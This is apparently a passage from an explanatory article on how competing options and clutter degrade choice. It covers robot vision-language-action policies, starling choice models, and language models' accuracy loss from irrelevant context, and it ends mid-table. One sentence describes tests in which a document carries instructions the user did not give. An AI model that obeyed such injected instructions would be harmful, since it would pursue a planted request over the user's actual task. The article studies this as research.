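Vision-language-action models are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually build them from a vision-language model and train them on demonstrations. These models are useful for studying competing responses because a tester can change the instruction while keeping the scene the same.

#### Removing the training object

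LIBERO is a popular set of simulated manipulation tasks in which many scenes have only one or a few trained tasks. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave policies instructions for other feasible tasks in the same scenes. In one set of 15 tasks, the instruction named an object that had only been part of the background during training. They recorded how often the gripper touched that object and how often the robot completed the task. They then removed the object used in training and repeated the instructions.

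The table shows each rate before and after they removed the training object. The last column divides success by contact.

| Policy | Contact with instructed object | Task success | Success per contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% → 31.9% | 1.1% → 14.4% | 16% → 45% |
| π0 | 70.9% → 92.7% | 34.4% → 51.1% | 49% → 55% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% → 68.5% | 24.4% → 54.4% | 62% → 79% |
| **Average** | **39.0% → 64.4%** | **20.0% → 40.0%** | **51% → 62%** |

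The training object competes with the target, so scenes that contain it are a conflict condition, while scenes without it come close to neutral clutter. On average, contact is about 25 points lower and success about 20 points lower when the training object is present. Other objects remained after it was removed, so there was no target-alone condition to show how much clutter itself lowers performance. Removing the training object also clears space for the arm. Replacing it with a distractor of the same size would have shown how much that space mattered.

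Contact depends on perceiving and selecting the object, while success per contact mostly reflects execution. π0's success rose 1.49-fold, the product of a 1.31-fold rise in contact and a 1.14-fold rise in success per contact. π0.5's success rose 2.2-fold, the product of a 1.74-fold rise in contact and a 1.28-fold rise in success per contact. Both policies improved mainly because they reached the right object more often. OpenVLA-OFT's first ratio is rough because, with 50 trials per task, it is based on only about 8 successes in 51 contacts.

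With the training object present, π0 touched the instructed object in 70.9% of trials and the training object in 37.1%. These add up to 108%, so it touched both in at least 8% of trials. In those trials, it may have changed course or brushed against one object on the way to the other, and only the saved paths could show which.

Much of the failure also remained after the training object was gone. On average, the policies missed the instructed object in 36% of trials and failed the task in 60%. A preference for the training object can't explain these failures unless it somehow persists without the object.

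#### How strongly the instruction counts

When Fang and colleagues left out the instruction on ordinary LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 69.1% of the time, π0.5 51.7% and π0 18.5%. The scene alone was often enough to determine the task. Where one scene served several tasks, success without an instruction was 10% or less. In the table above, OpenVLA-OFT, which needed the instruction least, also touched the newly named object least often, and π0 touched it most often. But this order doesn't hold in all of Fang and colleagues' other task sets, and three policies are too few to establish a rule.

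Fang and colleagues describe the competition with a formula much like the prior and evidence in the flanker model:

$$P(a \mid o, l) \propto P(a \mid o)\,P(l \mid a, o)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $o$ the image and $l$ the instruction. The first factor is how likely the policy is to take the action from the scene alone, and the second is how well the action fits the instruction. Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds from the scene are 19 to 1 for the training object over the target, and the odds from the instruction are 9 to 1 for the target. The combined odds are 19 to 9 for the training object, so the policy takes it 68% of the time even though the instruction has a strong influence. Raising the instruction's factor to the power of 1.5 increases its odds for the target to 27 to 1, and the training object's share falls to 41%.

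Fang and colleagues tried a similar adjustment on real policies. They computed each movement with and without the instruction and exaggerated the difference, by a factor of 1.5 for π0.5. Across four sets of tasks, this raised π0.5's contact with the instructed object from 30.8% to 40.5% and its success from 13.2% to 16.8%. When a separately trained model supplied the no-instruction movements, contact rose to 46.3% and success to 21.7%. OpenVLA-OFT's contact rose less, from 4.7% to 11.3%, even with a factor of 3.

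The improvement came without retraining the original policy, so in some failures the instruction was probably already pushing the arm towards the target, but too weakly, which is consistent with response competition. The improvement doesn't prove that the policy's goal was to obey, because strengthening the instruction could also overcome a genuine preference for the training object.

Trials with a physical robot arm produced errors that a preference for one kind of object can't explain, because the objects were three identical white cups. The researchers trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup but only one for each of the others. When the instruction named the left cup, the robot went for the middle one in 8 of 10 trials and picked it up every time. When the instruction named the right cup, it went for the middle one in 7 of 10. With three different drink cans and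 the same imbalance in training, it went for the named can in 19 of 20 trials with the two less familiar cans. With the cups, the robot may have repeated a familiar movement, or may not have learned what "left" and "right" referred to.

#### Policies that grasp whatever is there

Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, trained policies on 2,000 demonstrations with one grocery item on the table at a time. They then tested the policies with 0, 1, 4 and 7 distractors, with 100 trials at each level. All the policies succeeded at least 80% of the time with the target alone, but the ordinary ones fell below 10% as distractors were added. A version that hid irrelevant objects from the policy's view stayed above 90% with one distractor and around 80% with seven.

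The policies may never have learned to find the named object, so the drop of more than 70 points in clutter needn't mean that clutter destroyed that ability. In training, the only object on the table was always the right one, so the policies could succeed without using the instruction. A policy that ignored the instruction and grasped one of eight objects at random would score about 11% if 90% of its grasps succeeded.

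Another test supports this reading. Vo and colleagues put one object on the table and named a different one in the instruction, so the robot should have done nothing. π0.5 correctly did nothing in at most about 40% of trials, and the other ordinary policies did so in only 10–15%. Because these policies usually picked up a lone object even when the instruction named something else, their success with a lone target was weak evidence that they could follow the instruction at all.

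Hiding the distractors from a policy's camera images helps show why it fails in clutter. Among familiar items, π0 succeeded 5% of the time with ordinary images. It succeeded 71% of the time when another model picked out the relevant objects in each camera view and everything else was blanked out, and 83% when that model also matched the objects between the two cameras. Vo and colleagues retrained the policy for the altered images, so the training differed as well as the test images. But the distractors were still on the table, so physical obstruction can't have been the main cause of the original failures.

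#### Changing only the instruction

In *InstructMove*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) got a better result with π0.5. They trained it on simulated scenes in which several objects were plausible targets, then tested it in 100 scenes with a target and five objects of other kinds. The model reached the named object in 74% of scenes and lifted it in 48%. When they left each scene unchanged but named another visible object, it reached the new target in 72% and lifted it in 53%. A fixed preference for particular objects can't explain that result, because the same objects were targets in one run and distractors in the other.

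The instruction had less effect on whether the robot grasped anything. When the instruction was blank, contained only the word "object" or named something absent, the robot reached some object in 99–100% of scenes and lifted one in 64–66%. If such a robot fails to find its target, it will probably take something else by default. In a test with only a target and a rival, the only other object is the rival, so a default grasp looks like a preference for it.

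Adding distractors can reveal the difference. In an invented example, a scene holds a target, a rival and four distractors, all equally easy to reach, and the robot takes the wrong object in 50 trials. If it grasped indiscriminately, it would take the rival in about 10 of those trials. If it takes the rival in 40, something about the rival attracts it. The test should also include trials where the instruction names an absent object, to show which objects the robot takes when it has no valid target.

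### Goal, habit or interference

A robot that takes the training object against instructions could have learned to treat that object as a goal, or it could be repeating a habit, a movement that the scene triggers regardless of what it achieves. The response that interferes with the instructed one may itself be a habit, as reading is in the Stroop task, so interference is not a third category alongside goals and habits.

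Psychologists usually tell goal-directed actions from habits by changing the value of the outcome. In an experiment published in 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food, then paired the food with illness. They then tested the rats with the lever delivering no food, so the rats couldn't learn anything new about the outcome by pressing it. A rat that presses less in this test is using what it knows about the outcome, while one that presses as much as before is acting out of habit.

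This test doesn't transfer directly to most maze agents. After training, the network is fixed and usually receives no information about reward, so it can't adjust when the coin or gem becomes worthless. Continuing to go for the gem therefore doesn't show a habit. Resuming training with a new reward would let the network adjust, but would also teach it new behaviour. The test makes more sense for a policy that takes instructions, because the tester can state that an object is now useless or harmful, after checking that the policy interprets such statements correctly.

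The table gives the usual predictions for an agent that can perceive the target and has taken the rival instead.

| Test | Rival is the goal | Habit controls the action | Target is the goal, but the rival interferes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent that the rival has lost its value | Stops taking the rival | Still takes the rival | Little change |
| Name a different target | Still takes the rival | Still takes the rival | Usually goes to the new target |
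| Allow more time or another look | Still takes the rival | Still takes the rival | Fewer errors |
| Move the rival | Follows the rival | May go to its old place | Depends on how close the rival is |
| Let the agent continue after a wrong choice | Keeps the rival | Often finishes the trained routine | Goes back for the target |

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) give examples of habit in *LIBERO-PRO*. In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they removed the bottle, the robot still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they put a can of alphabet soup there, the robot grasped the soup. It also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of meaningless letters. They don't report how often these behaviors occurred.

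Their measurements with displaced objects are more systematic. Success for π0 and an earlier version of OpenVLA fell to zero once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place in the simulator, while π0.5 had some success up to about 0.4 units. Even with small shifts, the arm tended to head for the old location. An agent that wanted the object and could see it would have reached for the new location. A memorised movement is enough to explain this behaviour. The robot might instead have wanted the bottle and mistakenly perceived it in its usual place, but that explanation requires both a goal and a perceptual error.

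Fang and colleagues saw something similar in a longer task. Their robot had learned to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When the instruction mentioned only the apple, the robot often went on to add the banana. Habit would explain this, but so would a goal of having both fruits on the tray. When the instruction reversed the order, the robot often still put the apple down first. A goal of having both fruits on the tray wouldn't favour either order, so habit is the better explanation.

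The answer seems to vary between robot policies, and even between versions of one model. After training with several objects in view, π0.5 followed instructions naming a new target almost as well as those naming the original one. After training with single objects, it often grasped whatever was there. The studies used different robots and scenes, so the training data may not be the only cause. Still, any description of "π0.5's goal" should say how the tested version was trained.

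Response time is harder to vary in robots than in people, because a policy that processes each image only once gains nothing from a pause. Its failure to improve is therefore little evidence about its goals. Moving the arm more slowly, with a new image at every step, would give it more chances to change course. If a policy can reason in words before acting, the tester can vary how much it reasons. If more reasoning makes its wrong choices rarer, competition from a faster response is a good explanation for them. If its choices stay wrong, the cause could be either a habit or a wrong goal.

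## Predicting choices from behaviour towards single options

Vo and colleagues' robots grasped lone objects well but failed when there were several to choose from. Starlings provide the best evidence that behaviour towards single options can predict choices. The time a starling takes to accept each of two food sources when it meets them separately is a good guide to which one it will take when both are available.

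### Choice as a race

Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2010), in *Darwin’s “tug-of-war” vs. starlings’ “horse-racing”*, explain this with what they call the sequential choice model. A foraging bird mostly meets prey one at a time and has to decide whether to attack or keep searching. It attacks sooner if the prey is good compared with what else it could expect to find. It rarely meets two kinds of prey at the same moment, so natural selection has had little opportunity to produce a separate mechanism for choosing between them. In the model, the bird uses the same mechanism for two options as for one:

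1. From experience, the bird attaches a value to each option.
2. When an option appears, a tendency to respond builds up. It builds faster for more valuable options, with some random variation from one meeting to the next.
3. The bird acts when the tendency reaches a threshold. The time this takes is called the latency.
4. When two options appear together, both tendencies build up as usual and neither affects the other. The bird takes whichever option reaches the threshold first.

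In this race, the bird never compares the two options. Kacelnik and colleagues contrast it with a "tug-of-war", in which the bird weighs the options against each other and acts when the difference is large enough. A tug-of-war should make choices slower than responses to a lone option, whereas a race should, if anything, make them faster, because only the shorter of the two latencies is observed.

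Let $f_A(x)$ be the distribution of latencies to option A alone, and $\Phi_B(x)$ the probability that the latency to B alone is at most $x$. Then

$$P(A) = \int_0^\infty f_A(x)\,[1 - \Phi_B(x)]\,dx.$$

For each possible latency, the formula multiplies the chance that A takes that long by the chance that B takes longer, then adds the results.

The calculation is simplest with exponential latencies, where the bird is equally likely to respond in the next moment however long it has already waited. Suppose the mean latency is 1 second for A and 3 seconds for B. The response rates are then $\lambda_A = 1$ and $\lambda_B = 1/3$ per second, and

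$$P(A) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A + \lambda_B} = 75\%, \qquad \text{mean choice time} = \frac{1}{\lambda_A + \lambda_B} = 0.75 \text{ seconds}.$$

With exponential latencies, the mean latency is 0.75 seconds whichever option wins, compared with 1 second for A alone and 3 seconds for B alone. B speeds up more because it wins only when its latency is unusually short.

The means aren't enough to predict choices if the latencies have some other distribution. If A always took between 0.9 and 1.1 seconds and B between 2.8 and 3.2, the means could still be 1 and 3, but A's latency would be shorter every time. It is safer to draw pairs of latencies from those recorded and count how often A's is shorter.

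### Experiments with starlings

In these experiments, a bird pecks a central key to start a trial. One or two side keys then flash with symbols. One peck on a side key commits the bird to that option, which delivers food after a fixed delay. Latency is the time between the central peck and the side peck.

Latency seems to reflect willingness to accept an option. Kacelnik and colleagues describe an experiment in which starlings could either accept an option or peck a key to skip to the next trial. As the delay to food from the poorer option grew from 4 to 24 seconds, the birds took longer to accept it when it appeared alone, and they skipped it more often, up to 73% of the time. Latency and skipping rate were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.99).

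In *Simultaneous and sequential choice as a function of reward delay and magnitude*, Shapiro, Siller and Kacelnik (2008) tested the race model with 15 pairs of options that differed in the amount of food, the delay or both. They predicted each preference from how often the latency to one option alone was shorter than the next latency to the other. Predicted and observed shares fell close to a straight line with a slope near 1 ($R^2$ of 0.93 to 0.94), though these were averages across birds, which usually fit better than individual data. A model without a race did about as well. It valued each option at its amount of food divided by its total delay, and set the option's share of choices to its share of the total value. A good fit to choice shares therefore does not show that choices come from a race between the options.

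The model can also predict individual choices. In *Choice in multi-alternative environments*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and colleagues gave starlings four options with delays of 3, 6, 12 and 24 seconds, and then offered them all six possible pairs. The prediction that a bird would choose whichever option it had accepted faster when it last met each one alone was correct for 84% of choices. Using a weighted average of the last 32 meetings raised this to 93%. Much of this success may come from ranking the options correctly, since a rule that always picked the shorter delay might also have scored well. According to the paper, the predicted strength of preference only roughly matched the birds' choices.

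Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2013), in *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, designed a stricter test, with seven birds in the analysis. The birds met options one at a time, with delays to food of 5 or 10 seconds at some times of day and 10 or 20 seconds at others. The two 10-second options gave the same food, but one was the worse option in its context and the other was the better. The birds were faster to accept the one that was better in its context, and they chose it 69.7% of the time when the two appeared together. The race model had predicted 70.3%.

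The prediction was much less accurate for the choice between the 5-second option and the better 10-second one. The birds took the 5-second option 80.2% of the time, compared with a predicted 62.1%. When each option was presented alone, their median latencies were 0.57 and 0.65 seconds. These were probably close to the fastest they could peck, so even a large difference in value could barely affect them. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that something other than the race can drive choice when latencies are this short. So equal speed towards two objects presented alone is weak evidence that an agent values them equally.

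#### Speed of choice

The strongest evidence for a race is that choices tend to be faster than responses to the same option alone. In *Choosing fast and simply*, Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik (2020) trained 12 starlings with six options and analysed the nine birds that met their criteria. Each test day had up to 120 single-option trials and 120 choices, covering all 15 pairs. Average responses were as fast or faster in choices than with the option alone (p = 0.027). The effect was large for the poorest options. When a bird chose one of them over another option, it responded about 25 seconds sooner than when it met that option alone.

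In *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022) list four studies that found faster responses in choices than to single options and two that found no difference. They say that none found slower responses in choices. These results count against a slow comparison between the options, but they don't prove that the options raced independently. As Kacelnik and colleagues acknowledged in 2010, two tendencies added together would also reach a threshold sooner.

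Slower choices do occur in other settings. *Probing the decision-making mechanisms underlying choice between drug and nondrug rewards* (Vandaele, Lenoir and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed 12 years of experiments in which rats chose between cocaine and the sweetener saccharin. Of 31 rats with no training before the choice tests, 29 preferred saccharin, and these took longer to choose it than to accept it alone. Another 150 rats had at least 18 training sessions first. In this group, the rats that preferred cocaine and those with no clear preference chose cocaine faster than they accepted it alone. For saccharin, there was no reliable difference in the rats that preferred it or in those with no clear preference. Vandaele and colleagues suggest that rats compare options early in training and later respond more automatically. However, the single-option trials came first in every session, so changes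 during the session may have affected the comparison.

The rats' latencies also predicted their choices less well than the starlings' did. A statistical model using each trained rat's average latencies correctly classified it as preferring saccharin, cocaine or neither 53% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

People usually take longer to respond as the number of alternatives grows. Under the Hick-Hyman law, a standard formula, response time is proportional to $\log_2(n+1)$ for $n$ alternatives, so responding with two alternatives should take about 58% longer than with one. In a 2022 review, Kacelnik and colleagues wrote that they knew of no human study directly comparing response times to single options with response times in choices between them.

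### A null model for artificial agents

A null model is a prediction of what one would see if a suspected effect were absent. Here the suspected effect is that one object changes how the agent responds to another, and the race supplies the prediction. To test an agent with a red line as the target and a yellow gem as the rival, one could proceed as follows:

1. Run the agent repeatedly in each maze with only the line, then with only the gem, keeping the starting square and positions the same.
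2. Record the number of steps to the object. Treat a timeout as longer than any recorded time.
3. For each maze, draw one line-alone run and one gem-alone run at random. The shorter one wins, and ties count half for each.
4. Repeat this many times to get the predicted share of choices and the predicted time for each winner.
5. Run the agent with both objects and compare the results.

If the path the agent takes with only the line present crosses the square where the gem would be, the agent would have touched the gem first, so that draw should count as a win for the gem.

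The same fall in the target's share can have different causes, and response times help distinguish them. The table uses the earlier exponential latencies, with means of 1 second for the target alone and 3 seconds for the rival alone.

| What happens when both are present | Target's share | Mean time when target wins | Mean time when rival wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 75% | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
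| The agent spends 1 second comparing, then the race runs as usual | 75% | 1.75 s | 1.75 s |
| The agent fails to register the target in half the trials | 37.5% | 0.75 s | 2.55 s |
| The response to the target slows from 1 second to 5 | 37.5% | 1.88 s | 1.88 s |
| The response to the rival speeds up from 3 seconds to 0.6 | 37.5% | 0.38 s | 0.38 s |

In the third row, half the trials are ordinary races. In the other half, the agent responds as if the rival were alone, which takes 3 seconds on average. These slow responses raise the rival's mean time but leave the target's unchanged. So if the target's share of choices falls and the rival's response times are close to those recorded with the rival alone, the agent may be failing to perceive the target. Real latencies won't be exactly exponential, so the tester should simulate each row from the recorded times.

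Agreement with the race doesn't rule out a preference, because a starling's preference already affects its latencies. If the race predicts that an agent will take the rival 80% of the time and it does, the agent's behaviour towards each object has probably carried over to the choice, which makes the premise missing from the usual inference reasonable. The agent may still be slow towards the target because it has trouble detecting the target rather than because it values it less.

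A departure from the race model's prediction doesn't establish interference either. A starling that has learned to expect better options has a reason to hesitate over a poor one, but a maze agent doesn't if it loses reward with every step and has never had to turn down an object. Its latency will mostly reflect distance, so the model simply predicts that the agent will go to whichever object it can reach sooner. If the agent takes the rival object more often than predicted, it may have a strong preference that single-object times were too short to reveal, as with the starlings' 5-second option. The probability that the network gives to a first move towards each lone object may show differences that step counts miss.

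The two cases also differ physically. A bird can reach either key with one peck, but a maze agent often has to move away from one object to approach the other, so its travel times don't literally race. A better measure would be the time until it commits to one object, for example the time of its last turn towards the object it eventually reaches.

### Adding a third option

With exponential latencies, a third option in an independent race takes choices from the other two in proportion to their existing shares. If C also has a mean latency of 3 seconds, A wins 60% of the time, B 20% and C 20%. A is still chosen three times as often as B. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives, and people and animals often violate it.

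A race can produce such a violation. Suppose that A always takes 1 second, while B takes 0.5 seconds in a quarter of trials and 3 seconds in the rest. A beats B 75% of the time. If we add an option C that always takes 0.8 seconds, C wins 75% of the time, B still wins 25%, and A never wins. B is now chosen more often than A, even though no option affected the response to any other. One should compare choices among three objects with a simulated three-way race before concluding that the objects interfered.

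An option that the chooser can see but can't take is a cleaner test, because it should not affect a race between the other two.

#### Divisive normalization

In 2013 Louie, Khaw and Glimcher reported that people and monkeys chose the better of two options less consistently when a third option was more valuable. They explained this by divisive normalization, in which the brain scales down the value of each option according to the total value on offer. *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* describes the scaled value as the option's own value divided by a weighted sum of the values present. A simple version is

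$$v_i = \frac{V_i}{\sigma + \sum_j V_j},$$

where $V_i$ is the option's value on its own and $\sigma$ is a constant. Suppose that two options are worth 10 and 8, and that $\sigma = 2$. Their scaled values are 0.50 and 0.40. If an option worth 8 appears that the chooser can't take, they fall to about 0.36 and 0.29, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07. With random noise of 0.1 (one standard deviation) on each value, the chooser picks the better option 76% of the time without the third option and 69% with it.

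Through normalization, clutter can reduce performance even if the agent perceives everything and has the intended goal. The loss depends on how valuable the extra objects are, so a test with worthless distractors could underestimate it. Normalization never changes the order of the options, so it can push an agent towards choosing at random between target and rival, but it can't make an agent that values the target more take the rival in most trials.

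#### The dispute over the evidence

Researchers disagree even about whether a valuable third option makes choices more or less accurate. An earlier study reported that people chose more accurately when the third option was more valuable. In *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making*, Gluth, Spektor and Rieskamp (2018) could not replicate this in four experiments with 147 people, and didn't find it when they reanalysed the original data. Their results, which included eye tracking, fitted an account in which a valuable third option draws attention and so makes the choice less accurate. In 2020 Gluth and other colleagues repeated the 2013 human experiment and found no reliable drop in accuracy, although valuable third options still attracted people's gaze.

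*Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* partly reconciles the conflicting findings by reporting that harmful and helpful effects coexist in data from three sites. An average over many choices can hide both effects if they cancel out. The study in which stimulating part of the parietal cortex disrupted the harmful effect still describes little consensus on whether a distractor makes decisions better or worse.

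Normalization may also depend on the kind of choice. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* reports that normalization described the activity of monkeys' neurons well when the animals chose freely between two options that could both bring a reward, but poorly when only one could. An object beside an inert distractor resembles the case with one rewarding option, and an object beside a rival resembles the free choice, so good performance beside an inert distractor may not carry over to a conflict.

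How the chooser learned the values also matters. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* found that divisive normalization poorly describes the values people learn by trial and error. Starlings and most maze agents also learn values this way, so divisive normalization is a less likely explanation for a maze agent's mistakes, though the agent's network could still contain something similar.

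In the attraction effect, adding an inferior lookalike of an option makes people choose the original more often. *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice* points out that divisive normalization alone can't produce this, and suggests that the brain rescales each feature according to the values present. If an agent had a similar tendency, adding a grey gem to a maze with a red line and a yellow gem could make it take the yellow gem more often. A tester could check this by replacing the grey gem with a duller red line and seeing whether the agent then takes the original red line more often.

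### From two keys to a cluttered scene

The starling results hold for familiar options that the birds learned about one at a time, with at most two large flashing keys on display. Monteiro and colleagues' birds had up to 240 single-option trials a day for at least 15 days before facing any choices. The symbols always appeared in one of two places, so the birds could find them with almost no effort. The experiments are good evidence that an option's value carries over to choices, but they hardly test whether the ability to find the option does too.

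Predicting choices from responses to single objects assumes that the agent responds to each object as it would if that object were alone, which may not hold in clutter. Crowding can delay or prevent the response to a target, and response competition, as in the flanker task, can slow it even when the target is perceptible. An unfamiliar distractor may have either effect, and the agent has no learned response to it that could carry over.

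The race model predicts that an agent will choose the target less often in clutter even if the distractors don't interfere with its response to the target. Suppose that an agent takes 1 second on average to reach a lone target and 60 seconds to touch a lone distractor, with exponential latencies, and that the trial ends at the first contact. One distractor would lower the target's share of first contacts from 100% to 98%, and ten would lower it to 86%. That 14-point drop could arise just because there are more things to touch. If the measured drop with ten distractors were 40 points, the other 26 would be evidence that the distractors had changed how the agent responds to the target.

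## Testing language models with irrelevant text added

Asking a language model a question with no other text around it is like testing in a maze with a single target, which here is the correct answer. Adding irrelevant text creates a neutral-clutter condition, and any drop in accuracy is the effect of the clutter. This comparison is cleaner than the one in a maze because the question's wording stays the same and the extra text can't physically block anything.

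In an early study, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Shi and colleagues showed that irrelevant information can substantially lower models' accuracy in arithmetic. Later estimates of the loss vary widely. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added random documents, unrelated chat histories and misleading near-matches to 11 datasets and found drops of up to 80%. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before each question, and gpt-5.5's average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on each of four benchmarks.

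The added text differs between these studies. It can lower a model's performance by making the input longer, by containing something that resembles the answer, or by leading the model to reason less.

### Length

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put filler between the evidence needed to solve each problem and the question itself. They first checked whether a model could still repeat the evidence and the question exactly. With the input extended to 30,000 tokens of essays, Llama 3.1 8B did so for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, about as often as with the short versions, but its accuracy in solving the problems fell by 24.2 points. The recitation test serves the same purpose as asking a vision-language model whether it sees the red line. It showed that the model could identify the information it needed, though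 it often failed to use it.

The content of the essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Llama and another small open model, Mistral 7B, still lost at least 7 points on every task with 30,000 spaces added. Llama lost 48 points on a task that only required adding three numbers. When they moved the evidence next to the question and put the spaces before both, the models still lost up to 20 points, so the distance between evidence and question can't be the only cause.

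They also blocked the two models from attending to the filler, which left only a gap in position between the evidence and the question. At 30,000 tokens, this lowered the models' scores by 8 to 50 points, depending on the task. Llama's score on a coding test fell from 57.3% to 7.3%, a much larger drop than when the filler was blank spaces. But a long blocked-out gap is itself an unusual input, which may explain part of the drop.

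The closed models mostly did better with blank spaces. At 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost at most 7 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school mathematics. A Claude model did much worse on four-option multiple-choice questions, falling from 82.2% to 14.6%. But guessing would score 25%, so the model was probably refusing to answer or answering in a form that the scoring missed. Claude's results on two other tasks are identical to the decimal, probably because of a copying error, so its figures deserve little weight. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025.

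Mistral solved 70.6% of the school mathematics problems on their own, but only 35.5% with about 26,000 tokens of essays added. It solved 66.7% when Du and colleagues had it recite the evidence and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. Shah and colleagues count a change of prompt as tuning, so by their standard Mistral would qualify as capable of solving these problems in long inputs despite its low score. The network may also retain the information, since *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) reports that the internal representation of a question's subject persists when irrelevant text is present.

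### Decoys that resemble the answer

In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues hid a sentence stating a secret code among other sentences and asked a small model, Gemma 3 4B, for the code. The model was right every time with up to 400 unrelated sentences. It was also right every time with up to 100 decoys, which resembled the target sentence but stated codes with a different label, such as "backup code".

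Accuracy fell when decoys used the same wording as the target sentence and differed only in the number. With one such decoy among 50 distractors, accuracy dropped to 67%, and with two it dropped to 33%. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, so the 95% intervals are wide, at about 42–85% and 15–58%.

This test has a more basic problem. If two sentences state the secret code in the same words but give different numbers, nothing in the text shows which is right. A model can do no better than guess, and the results are close to what guessing would produce.

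| Identically worded decoys | Observed accuracy | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 7% | 17% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% |
| 20 | 7% | 5% |
| 35 | 7% | 3% |
| 50 | 0% | 2% |

With 15 trials per row, chance could easily produce any of the differences. The steep fall isn't good evidence that decoys interfere with finding an answer, because these questions had no identifiable answer. Ghaffari and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes listed several codes, which is a reasonable response to an ambiguous question.

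Another of their experiments avoids this problem. Each prompt contained 300 records, totaling about 20,000 tokens, and a question such as which castle belongs to the fantasy character Stannis Baratheon. Only one record answered the question. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no errors when the other records were about unrelated objects or different kinds of facts from the same fictional world. When every record had the same format but named a different character, Claude's accuracy fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's to 96.7%. Only Claude's drop of 11 points (interval 3 to 22) was statistically reliable.

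The models had to cite the record they used, which helps show where they went wrong. Claude cited the right record only 88.9% of the time, so its errors began when it was finding or selecting the record. GPT-4.1 always cited the right record, even when it gave one of its few wrong answers, so its errors came after that step.

Decoys about characters with the same surname caused fewer errors, although they also used the same format. Claude made no errors in 32 usable trials with these decoys, compared with four in 36 when the names were unrelated. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in nine, so it may not be a real effect. More than a third of Claude's calls also failed because of timeouts and other technical problems, and the remaining calls may not be typical. Still, a tester shouldn't assume that decoys become harder to reject with every feature they share with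 the target.

If a document includes a request that the user didn't make, the test becomes a conflict condition, because carrying out that request competes with the user's task. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tests such distractor instructions and reports that all the models tested assigned higher probability to the correct output than to one that followed the distraction. This suggests that the models could distinguish the two, as a person in a Stroop task can, but giving the correct output a higher probability doesn't guarantee that a model will produce it.

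### Less reasoning about the same problem

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five of these models 400 olympiad mathematics problems, first alone and then after a long passage of Shakespeare. With the passage added, all five wrote less reasoning and solved fewer problems.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Change in reasoning length |
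|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% |

The models didn't seem confused about what to do. Rodionov and colleagues inspected Qwen3-32B's reasoning most closely, and it contained at most a brief remark that the passage was irrelevant. The model reached its first candidate answer only 12% sooner than without the passage, but its reasoning after that point was 36% shorter, so most of the reduction was in checking.

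Rodionov and colleagues tested whether irrelevant text makes the model stop sooner even when its reasoning so far is the same. They removed the last 64 tokens from saved reasoning and had the model continue it with different amounts of irrelevant text in the prompt. Within the next 64 tokens, the model finished 21% of the time with no added text, 26% with 128 tokens of it and 46% with 16,000. It also expressed more confidence in the same reasoning when the irrelevant text was present.

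Shorter reasoning may explain only part of the lost accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that models had produced after the Shakespeare passage and added a sentence telling them to check everything again. When they left the passage in, Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% and Qwen3.5's from 67.8% to 68.5%. When they removed it before the recheck, Gemma reached 71.8%, close to its original 72.7%, but Qwen3.5 reached only 69.3%, well short of its original 74.5%. These differences are small for 400 problems, but they suggest that irrelevant text can make checking less effective as well as less frequent.

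Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Olmo 3 7B, on examples with irrelevant text added. Afterwards it reasoned for almost as long with 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text as without, but its accuracy had not clearly recovered. On a set of easier mathematics problems, adding a long irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before fine-tuning. Adding a series of earlier exchanges about other problems lowered it by 6.3 points, compared with 5.4 before.

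The effect may be weaker in some newer models. When Zhang and colleagues added made-up words to general-knowledge and reasoning questions, gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting wrote 20% less reasoning. At the same setting, gpt-5.5 wrote 1% less and gpt-5.4 wrote 10% more. The filler and the questions differed from those in the Shakespeare experiment, so these results don't show that gpt-5.5 would be equally stable on olympiad problems.

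### Answers that flip behind a stable average

An average can stay the same while individual answers change in both directions, so Gpt-5.5's nearly constant averages don't by themselves show that its competence carries over to cluttered prompts. This invented example gives the share of repeated runs in which a model answers each of five questions correctly.

| Question | Bare | With irrelevant text | Change |
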